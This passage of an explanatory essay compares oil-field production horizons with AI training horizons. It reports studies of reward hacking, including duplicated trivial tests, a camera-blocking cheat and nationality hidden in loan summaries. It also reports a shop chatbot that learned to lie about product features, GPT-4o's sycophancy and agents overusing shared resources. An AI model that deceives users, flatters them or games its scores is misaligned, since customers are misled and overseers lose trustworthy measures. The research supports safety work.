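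The gas stayed available for later. In 2022 the government approved adjusted production permits for Troll and two other fields to help keep gas exports high, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Enabling high Norwegian Gas Production*. In 2025 the regulator allowed the operator to export gas through equipment that had previously injected gas to recover more oil, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Green light for export via gas pipeline from Troll B*. Norskpetroleum, the official information site, states that the drilling of new oil wells has ended, though the companies will regularly reconsider whether more are needed. Reuters' *Equinor Receives Permission to Start Troll Production* describes a further development with eight new wells to speed up gas production.

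This order of events fits the usual practice of producing the oil first. We can't tell from it how much oil the refusal saved, because nobody ran the field under Statoil's plan. If Haga was wrong to refuse, the companies would sell the gas later and lose some of its present value, but a mistaken approval might have made some of the oil permanently unrecoverable.

### Comparing caps, duties and plans

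Each kind of rule requires different knowledge and leaves a different gap:

| Kind of rule | What the regulator needs to know | How a company could comply and still lose oil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cap on the rate | The rate at which this reservoir, with these wells, starts to lose oil | Stay under a cap that is out of date or applies to the wrong quantity |
| General duty, judged case by case | How much the field would recover if the company ran it differently | Defend a fast rate with a favourable model or a high discount rate |
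| Approved plan with regular reports | Whether the plan is good and whether the field is behaving as it predicted | Follow an unambitious plan after learning that the field could yield more |

A cap is the easiest of these to enforce, because the inspector only has to compare a meter reading with a number. But a cap on oil alone may not limit the total liquid drawn from a well. Suppose a regulator caps oil production from the well in the coning example at its critical rate of 135 barrels a day. Once water makes up 67 per cent of the liquid, the operator could draw 400 barrels of liquid a day, about three times the critical rate, and still comply, because only 132 barrels would be oil. A cap on total liquid would prevent this, though it might also force the operator to abandon a well that could still produce oil profitably.

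A cap on a whole reservoir has a similar weakness, because the operator can stay under it while running one well hard enough to draw in water. The US rules also allow the supervisor to cap individual wells. Either cap needs revision over time, because the critical rate falls as the water level rises.

Routine tests might not alert the regulator to a water cone. US offshore operators must test each producing well at least once every six months, holding the flow steady for six hours and then measuring it for at least four. A well could still pass the test with a cone just below its perforations.

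A general duty can adapt to such changes and can also cover gas fields where producing too slowly is the mistake. Its weakness is that the company has the best data, while the regulator has to argue about how the field would perform if it were produced differently. The phrase "sound economics" makes this harder, because a company that demands a 30 per cent return can honestly call a project uneconomic even if it would produce much more oil at a lower return. At Troll, the regulator was in a better position than usual because Hydro had its own data and models and was willing to contradict Statoil, and the state-owned company Petoro held 56 per cent of the field.

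Plans let a regulator raise objections before a company has paid for its platforms and wells. US rules for offshore Alaska also require a yearly report on what the company has done, and will do, to prevent waste and maximize ultimate recovery. A company can write such a report without changing how it runs the field, and the original plan may be a poor standard for judging the company. When the Norwegian field Ekofisk started up in 1971, the plan was to recover 17 per cent of its resources. By 2011 the companies expected to recover more than 50 per cent, partly because they had injected water. If the regulator had only checked that the companies kept to the first plan, they could have complied and left most of that additional oil in the ground.

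## Experiments with AI agents trained on immediate or later results

AI researchers can run a comparison that isn't possible in a real oil field. They can train two copies of the same program, change how far into the future results count toward its score or how soon someone grades it, and compare what the copies do. In some of these experiments, a chatbot learned to mislead its users because feedback came too early, while in others an agent learned to cheat when it was trained with a longer horizon.

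### Ratings given before the consequences

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the program scores highly. People usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends, before they have acted on the advice. Their ratings therefore partly reflect how well they expect the advice to work, and the chatbot's words shape that expectation.

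Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of this in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three products, each with a price and eight other features. Only the chatbot can see the full list, so the customer has to ask it. The customer then buys a product or leaves. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible result is 1.

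The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small, older models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. In one version of the training, it compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, it first made its purchases and learned whether they had the required feature. A program simulated the consequences, so nobody had to wait for them.

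For Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Feedback during training | Customers' average rating, from −1 to 1 | Average value to the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. It got almost perfect ratings, yet at least 71 per cent of its customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. During training, its ratings rose while the value to customers fell.

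Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbots about equally, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight, so these ratings showed almost no sign that one of them was misleading people. After people learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64 per cent regretted their decision, compared with 23 per cent with the second. The participants were shopping for assigned products and reading answers written in advance, so they may have been less careful than people spending their own money.

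A language model, rather than people, gave the feedback used in training. In a separate check, the model chose the same shop as a majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, which is reassuring, though ten is a small sample.

Hindsight has a horizon too. Suppose the evaluator sees the consequences up to $N$ steps after the conversation. Liang and colleagues show that the resulting error in comparing two courses of action is at most

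$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{max}-r_{min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{max}$ and $r_{min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten steps of hindsight leave a possible error of 31 per cent of the widest difference there could be, and 20 steps leave 11 per cent. The error becomes negligible only if the evaluator sees far enough. In the example of the two oil production plans, four years of hindsight would show the fast plan's gains and none of its losses.

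The evaluator also has to see the relevant consequences. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable model, though another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer later learned that the racks were adjustable, but never learned about the cheaper machine. Training with this kind of hindsight penalizes false claims about the product a customer buys, but doesn't penalize the chatbot for failing to mention other products.

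### Training on one step at a time

The shop experiment may give developers a reason to train AI agents on final results, but researchers at Google DeepMind worry that doing so can lead to reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified reward in a way its designers did not want. If later rewards count towards the training of earlier steps, an agent can learn to use its early steps to make the later rewards easier to get, and each step may look harmless to the person checking it.

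Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training the agent with the shortest possible horizon and letting someone else supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a program, judges how useful that action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens.
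3. The training algorithm reinforces the action according to its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. Nothing that happens later affects this.
4. The agent takes its next action, and the algorithm treats it separately in the same way.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the actions that maximize

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$. MONA looks for the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes

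$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval.

The approval serves the same purpose as a terminal value in a controller with a short planning window. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after the action, MONA finds an equally good policy. If the approval reflects what a human expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But the agent gets no credit for a plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

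Jiang and colleagues argue that a shorter horizon can protect a planner from random errors in its forecasts. MONA uses a short horizon for a different reason, since it is meant for an agent that forecasts well but has been given a faulty score.

#### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the program, each with an input and the expected output. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have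 been too good at the start for training to improve it.

The experiment compared ten agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to ten trained with MONA. Both groups received the same reward for each step. The only difference was that, under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also counted towards the training of the test-writing step.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating heavily. For a problem that asked for a program to sort a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged. The test was correct, so it earned a good grade, and the program passed it every time. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points under the length penalty. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

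The ordinary agents earned more training reward than the agents trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA agents also tried cheating by writing easy tests during training, but MONA never credited the resulting reward to the step that wrote the test.

Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, an agent summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision. The ordinary agents learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, but the MONA agents did not.

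#### Varying the horizon

The third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the horizon. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the task as soon as it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but it could still perform well without cheating at some horizon. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began cheating only at longer horizons. The safe horizon therefore depends on how long it takes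 to set up the cheat, which a developer usually won't know in advance.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data DeepMind released for a neural-network version of this experiment. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

In that experiment, the approval came from a perfect solution to the task. Heath replaced it with approval from simple programs that had learned from examples to recognize good behaviour and cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, so it may have lacked the skill to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. It is unclear whether longer training would have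 brought back the good behaviour, the cheating or both.

#### What a one-step horizon costs

MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. An agent managing an oil field would learn to hold back a well's production only if the overseer could see why that would help.

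MONA is unnecessary in Go, where the score is exactly what the designers want, so this drawback is easy to avoid there. It is worth accepting when the score is faulty and the designers can't tell whether a surprising strategy is brilliant or a cheat. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct any cheating.

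MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer.

### Agents that share a stock

Each of these experiments used a single agent. When several agents share a resource, they may use it up because they don't look far enough ahead, or because each expects the others to take whatever it leaves. Companies that pump from the same oil pool have this second reason to extract quickly.

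*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Starting from a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons, or 10 tons each, every month indefinitely.

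Suppose one agent leaves an extra ton of fish in a lake that has room for it, and a month later the lake holds two tons more than it otherwise would. A sole owner would get both tons, so it gains by waiting unless next month's fish are worth less than half as much as this month's. But if five agents split the next catch equally, the one that waited gets back only 0.4 tons, so it loses even if it doesn't discount the future. One of five agents might therefore empty the lake because the others would take most of what it left, whereas a sole owner who does so is impatient or has misunderstood how fish multiply.

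Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and two similar resources. The best, GPT-4o, made the resource last the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Many models never did, and several used it all up in the first month. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month caught only 20 tons each, compared with 120 tons each over the 12 months for agents that together caught 50 tons a month.

Piatti and colleagues think the agents overfished mainly because the models failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. To test this, they added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating how much the agents could take before the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The added sentence did not change the rivalry between agents, so the improvement suggests that poor foresight caused part of the overfishing. The added sentence may also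 have worked as a hint about how the agents should behave.

Rivalry or mistrust also affected the results. When Piatti and colleagues removed the agents' discussions, overuse of the resource rose by about 22 per cent. When a selfish newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the experiment and likewise found that large models generally did better than small ones.

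#### Telling rivalry from impatience

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with calculated benchmarks. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) manage households that have spare electricity by day and need more at night. The households share an energy reserve that refills fastest when partly full. Each agent is told to keep its own electricity running. The agents can store energy, reduce some of their use and draw on the reserve, but they can't communicate or see what the others take.

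All three groups kept the reserve healthy as long as demand didn't exceed the most it could replace in a round. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that maximum, all three drew the reserve down too far. At 20 per cent, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, and the same agents later had less electricity.

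To see whether rivalry could explain this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what an ideal planner would do for the whole group, and what ideal households would do if each cared only about its own supply. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, which gives an effective horizon of 20 rounds, both the planner and the selfish households kept the reserve going. The selfish households drained it only when they gave later rounds less weight. Self-interest alone therefore didn't make draining the reserve inevitable, and the models behaved like players with a shorter horizon.

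That comparison describes how the reserve fell, not how the models chose. The ideal players knew exactly how the reserve worked and what to expect from one another. A language model might value later rounds just as highly but misjudge how quickly the reserve refills, or expect the others to drain it. Giving one model control of the whole reserve would be a more direct test, because it would have no rivals. Two of the three models are also small, low-cost versions, so stronger models might do better.

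More reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents both less short-sighted and more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. In a different game it cites, agents could pay to punish those who didn't contribute. Models built for reasoning more often avoided paying and relied on others' contributions, which left everyone worse off, including themselves.

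In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and can write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down. They had enough foresight to draft a solution, so a short horizon can't fully explain the collapse. Some of these rules would have removed members from the group, which an agent might oppose for ethical reasons. Giving the agents more time to reason and starting them with a shared store of resources both helped somewhat.

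### Penalties for losing options

A designer could instead penalize an agent for making later goals harder to reach. If a score omits something important, designers can make the agent keep it constant, but only if they have thought of it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a method meant to protect things that nobody has listed. The agent gets several extra goals, which may be random, and loses points if an action changes how well it could achieve them.

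*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this method, describes a penalty that can take this form:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on extra goal $i$ after that action, and $a_0$ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator only puts the changes on a common scale, assuming the extra rewards are positive.

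The four-year oil controller shows how this could work. Each plan counts as one action, and the only extra goal is to produce as much oil as possible after year four. Doing nothing leaves 1,000 recoverable units, the slow plan 600 and the fast plan 120. The slow plan scores $400-0.4\lambda$ and the fast plan $640-0.88\lambda$. The controller picks the slow plan if $\lambda$ is between 500 and 1,000, and does nothing if it is above 1,000. Setting $\lambda$ between 500 and 1,000 is the same as giving each remaining unit a terminal value between 0.5 and 1, and it requires the same model of the damage from water.

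The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which reduces the agent's incentive to build up or protect particular abilities. This could be a drawback in an oil field, where the controller would lose points if injecting water made more oil recoverable later.

The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designers care about. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that adding a single randomly generated goal let an agent complete its task while avoiding many side effects. They tested this in simulations, where the agent could practise. A random goal might protect an oil field less well if it were unrelated to the oil still in the rock.

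*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a related approach, in which the agent earns extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might give it later. A simple version could give the agent a reason to stop people from using things it might need. The paper's method avoids that incentive, but it had not yet been extended to environments with random events.

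### Evidence or judgment about later consequences

The shop experiment and MONA both give the training process information about later consequences, even though they seem to support opposite approaches. Liang and colleagues improved a chatbot by letting evaluators see later evidence about the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues improved an agent by keeping later results out of its training and relying on the overseer's judgment of later consequences.

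Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval is based on results. In the loan experiment, they had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan using the agent's summary, then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey the applicant's nationality, even though it was trained on only one step. They cite Liang and colleagues and argue that for future superhuman systems, judgment would be a safer basis for feedback than hindsight.

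This is consistent with the shop result because the evidence was different. The chatbot couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution by writing about it. The score for loan decisions rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent, and the agent could influence the decision through its summary. Evidence about later results improves training when it measures what people want and the agent can't manipulate it. If either condition fails, more hindsight can reward the agent for cheating more effectively.

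Judgment fails in different cases, such as when the judge is misled. The customers in the shop gave the misleading chatbot high ratings because they relied on its own description of the products to judge future results. An agent trained with MONA could learn to persuade its overseer in the same way, though an overseer with independent information would be harder to fool.

An oil company could combine the two approaches. The records of old fields show what eventually happened to wells that produced quickly, and a new controller can't alter those records. Engineers could use them to better judge how fast a well should produce. They could then score the controller's settings on that judgment, without waiting decades for water to reach the wells. They would probably still reject a good strategy that no one had tried in the older fields.

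## Short-term gains and later costs in deployed AI systems

ADNOC uses software called RoboWell to adjust some of its oil wells without waiting for an engineer. RoboWell runs gas-lift wells, where injected gas helps the liquid rise. World Oil's *Halliburton, AIQ, ADNOC launch AI-enabled autonomous well control solution to maximize production* (2023) reports its launch at North East Bab, an onshore field in Abu Dhabi. RoboWell reads live data from each well and keeps changing the settings to maximize production within specified operating limits.

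ADNOC first used RoboWell offshore in 2024, at the Nasr field. In July the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported that RoboWell was running on an initial 10 wells there, and that ADNOC had scheduled it for more than 300 wells across its fields by the end of the year. In its sustainability report for 2024, ADNOC said it planned to expand RoboWell to more than 500 wells. The company's review of 2025 mentions RoboWell and 200 uses of AI but gives no number of wells, so the 10 at Nasr are the latest firm count.

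The published results are a saving of up to 30 per cent in lift gas and a rise of up to 5 per cent in operating efficiency. These are best-case figures, so the average could be much lower. AIQ, the company that developed RoboWell, was already quoting both figures when it announced the first offshore wells, so they probably come from the onshore field. According to ADNOC's *Sustainability Report 2025*, AIQ is a joint venture between ADNOC and a partner, so the seller and the customer share an interest in reporting good results.

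Nobody appears to have published an estimate of RoboWell's effect on ultimate recovery. The effect can't be measured directly yet, because RoboWell has run only since 2023 and the fields are still producing.

The saving in lift gas isn't evidence of overproduction. Gas lift lowers the pressure in the well, which increases the drawdown, but past a certain point more gas mainly adds friction and the well produces less. A controller that finds wells beyond that point can save gas without losing oil. The risk arises if the operator sends the saved gas to other wells to raise their output, because this increases the drawdown there and pulls harder on any water below.

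RoboWell's effect on long-term value therefore depends heavily on its operating limits. World Oil mentions limits that keep the wells stable and reduce the risk of stoppages. If reservoir engineers also set a maximum rate for each well, RoboWell resembles the lower controller in a two-level scheme, which follows a long-term plan set by the upper level. If the limits protect only the equipment, RoboWell could hold a well above its critical rate more steadily than a person would. Nasir and Durlofsky, by contrast, rewarded their simulated controllers for value over a field's whole life.

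### How much of the industry uses such systems

ADNOC is buying much more automation. *In Abu Dhabi the oil and gas industry gets a glimpse*, in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, reports a $920 million contract to fit more than 2,000 onshore wells with AI-enabled remote controls by 2027. Gulf News' *ADNOC gets new AI platform, inks three robotics deals at ADIPEC 2025* describes AiPSO, a platform for optimizing production that starts at eight sites and should cover all of ADNOC's fields by 2027. JPT's *AIQ Announces $340 Million Contract From ADNOC for Deployment of Agentic AI* reports a separate contract for AI agents that do work such as geological modelling and monitoring. AIQ is also trying to sell energy companies an operating system called Genesis, and Warner (2026), in *AI firm AIQ pilots new tools for oil patch*, writes that six months of war have made its rollout more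 urgent.

Other companies have automated more wells than the 10 at Nasr. JPT describes a gas-lift programme on more than 1,300 wells, in which models keep updating the injection rates from well tests. It also reports that ExxonMobil is extending automatic pump control to all its wells in the Permian Basin in the United States. That system makes about 20 checks, including whether the surface equipment can handle the flow, and has significantly affected production volumes.

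The latest worldwide count of traceable AI projects in oil and gas, dated 5 December 2026, is 77. It appears in *全球油气领域人工智能应用提速* ("AI use in the global oil and gas sector speeds up"), a Qilu Evening News (2026) story credited to the state broadcaster CCTV. About 53 of the projects (69 per cent) have reached first commercial use or wider rollout. Most of the benefits come from a few leading uses, and many projects have not yet produced a quantifiable gain.

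A count of projects is a poor measure of how many wells a program controls. One Chinese system diagnoses faults in the pumping units of more than 8,000 wells, and the number of wells per worker has risen from 3.5 to 11.5. The system saves labour but does not decide how fast a well should produce. Most AI in China's oil and gas industry still does fairly basic work, such as compiling statistics and diagnosing simple faults, according to *AI下沉油田，还有三块“硬骨头”要啃* ("AI reaches the oilfields, with three hard problems left"; 朱 and 王, 2026). Many of the country's older sites lack the sensors and electric valves that an autonomous controller would need.

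Some of the later harm would occur outside the oil field. *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* (Martin, 2026) reports a study projecting that AI-driven productivity gains at fossil fuel companies will raise global emissions by nearly 5 per cent. A score based on a well's output would not include those emissions.

### Google's experiments with advertising

Internet companies can measure delayed costs far more easily than oil companies can, because they have millions of users, can run randomized experiments on them, and need to wait months rather than decades for the results.

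A search engine that shows more ads earns more money the same day. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, a habit known as ads blindness. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how to measure this habit on Google's search pages.

An ordinary test would show extra ads to one random group of users and compare its clicks with those of another group. The result would mix the effect of the changed page with the effect of changes in users' habits. Hohnhold and colleagues used two methods to separate these effects. In the first, they showed the groups different ads for a long period and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned. The drawback is that this method measures the learning only at the end, when users are already starting to unlearn the habit.

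The second method gives an answer while the test is running. One group sees the extra ads every day. Each day, the experimenters also show the extra ads to a fresh random set of users, who see them for that day only. Both groups see the same kind of page, so if the long-exposed group clicks less, its users have learned to click less.

Learned blindness builds up gradually, then levels off, so the usual test of a few weeks can lead a company to adopt extra ads that eventually reduce revenue. In a hypothetical case, extra ads raise revenue by 5 per cent at once, but learned blindness eventually cuts clicks by 6 per cent, with about 63 per cent of that drop occurring in the first 60 days. On day 28, revenue from the group shown more ads is still 2.7 per cent higher than from the other group. The advantage disappears after about 95 days, and in the long run the extra ads reduce revenue by 1.3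 per cent.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that people learned to click ads less often after seeing irrelevant ads or poor landing pages, and more often after seeing good ones. The researchers used the long experiments to build a model that predicts this learned effect from early measurements, so Google no longer had to wait for long-term results from every new test. Google then gave ad quality more weight in the auction that decides which ads appear, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

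The measurements probably understate how much users learned from bad ads. Google identified users by cookies, which are small files stored in the browser. People who delete their cookies look like new users, even though they remember those ads. The click rate also leaves out people who have switched to another search engine.

### Facebook's test of fewer notifications

Meta tested the reverse, accepting less activity at first in the hope of more later. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), from the Analytics at Meta blog, describes an experiment in which some Facebook users received far fewer notifications, limited to those most relevant to them. At first these users visited the app less than the comparison group. The gap closed over the following months, and after about a year they were more satisfied and used the app more than the comparison group.

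A test of two or three weeks would have led to a decision to keep sending the notifications. One likely reason for the reversal is that people who get many irrelevant alerts stop looking at them or switch them off, so each alert sent today makes the next one less effective. An alert still counts as a success that day if it brings someone back to the app.

App use is also a proxy, since someone who spends more time on Facebook isn't necessarily better off. The test shows that Meta's short-term measure was a poor guide to its own long-term one. Meta could undo this mistake, because users started paying attention again when the notifications improved. In an oil well, by contrast, a water cone may remain after the operator slows production.

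### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

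A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users can press thumbs-up long before they find out whether the advice was any good, and Liang and colleagues reproduced this flaw in their simulated shop.

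The company's checks before the launch had the same weakness. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery. It launched the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

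OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy and let some users volunteer to test new versions early. Most of these changes add judgement or a missing measurement, but none requires waiting months to see how people fare after following a model's advice.

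This case is weaker evidence about time horizons than the Google and Facebook experiments. OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to measure its long-term effects. It also made several changes at once, so the evidence for the thumbs-up signal's role rests on the company's own diagnosis. A longer test would have revealed the problem if users had eventually lost trust in the flattering model, but even a year of ratings would have favoured flattery if they had kept enjoying it.

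### Faster programming

Programmers have long worried that code written in a hurry is harder to change later, a problem they call technical debt. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for technical debt in open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The study compared about 800 of these projects with a larger set of similar projects that showed no sign of using Cursor, following both groups month by month.

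The projects using Cursor added far more code in the first month, with a smaller gain in the second. The gain in speed then faded, but code complexity stayed about 40 per cent higher and warnings from automatic checking tools about 30 per cent higher. In a further analysis, more complexity and more warnings predicted slower work later on.

Some of the added complexity probably comes from having more code. The projects also chose when to adopt Cursor, and some may have done so just before a burst of work that would have ended anyway. Matching each project to similar ones reduces this problem but can't remove it. AI tools have also improved a great deal since then.

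Newer evidence is more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. That share should have risen if haste had introduced many obvious faults.

With twice as many changes and the same share reversed, the firm had about twice as many reversals, but it also kept about twice as many good changes. Developers revert a change that breaks something, usually soon after it goes in. They rarely revert code that works but makes the next feature harder to build. So the firm could have avoided a rise in faulty changes and still have accumulated the complexity found in the Cursor projects. Developers told to double their number of changes can also split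 the same work into smaller ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180 per cent rise in activity, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

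This gap may exist because testing, reviewing and deciding what to build have not sped up as much as writing code, and some of the extra work may lead to future releases. The gap is therefore not necessarily a later harm. But a manager who judged the tools by coding activity would greatly overestimate what customers received.

### Measuring late effects sooner

The most direct way to find a delayed cost is a long-term holdout, a random group of users that a company leaves on the old system for months after everyone else has switched. The company keeps comparing the two groups, so it can see an early gain shrink or reverse. The drawback is that if the new system is better, the held-back users miss the improvement. Holdouts also become less reliable over time, as people change devices, delete cookies or hear about the new features from friends.

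A company that can't wait may instead use early indicators that have predicted the late outcome in the past. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how to do this. The first step uses older records that contain both kinds of data to learn the average late outcome $Y$ for each set of early results $S$:

$$h(s)=E[\,Y\mid S=s\,]$$

The second step applies this formula to a new experiment in which only the early results are available:

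$$\text{estimated long-term effect}=E[\,h(S)\mid\text{new system}\,]-E[\,h(S)\mid\text{old system}\,]$$

Researchers had followed participants in a California job-training programme for nine years. In a test on this programme, the method predicted the effect on average employment over the full period from employment in the first year and a half alone.

The estimate is correct only if the new system affects the late outcome entirely through the early results, so that people with the same early results have the same expected late outcome whichever system they used. The link between the early results and the late outcome must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

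Both assumptions fail for an oil well that is drawing in water. The slow plan produces 100 units a year and recovers 1,000 in total, while the fast plan produces 160 a year at first and recovers 760. An engineer might have records from older fields, all produced slowly, where ultimate recovery was ten times the first year's output. A surrogate index based on those records would predict 1,600 units for the fast plan and 1,000 for the slow one. It would favour the fast plan by 600 units, although that plan actually recovers 240 fewer. High early output was a sign of a large reservoir in the older fields, but here it only shows that the valve is open wider. Early output also does not measure the rising water, which causes the damage.

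To fix this, the engineer would need records from fields where operators had extracted oil at different rates, rather than more data of the same kind. The engineer would also need an early indicator that responds to the water, such as the underground voltage signal researchers have proposed for detecting it.

The method does much better when the early and late outcomes are closely related. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with those based on day-63 results about 95 per cent of the time. However, the early data would have identified only about two-thirds to four-fifths of the changes that the day-63 results would have supported launching. Sixty-three days is also short compared with the year Facebook's result took to reverse.

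ADNOC could run a holdout test of RoboWell by randomly choosing which wells stay under manual control. But as with shale wells, a well run by RoboWell might take oil from the manual well beside it. Assigning whole fields, or separate parts of a field, to automated or manual control would reduce this problem but leave far fewer cases to compare. Engineers could then track the water level as well as the oil rate, and after a few years update their reservoir models to estimate whether the automated fields would eventually recover more or less oil than the manual ones.
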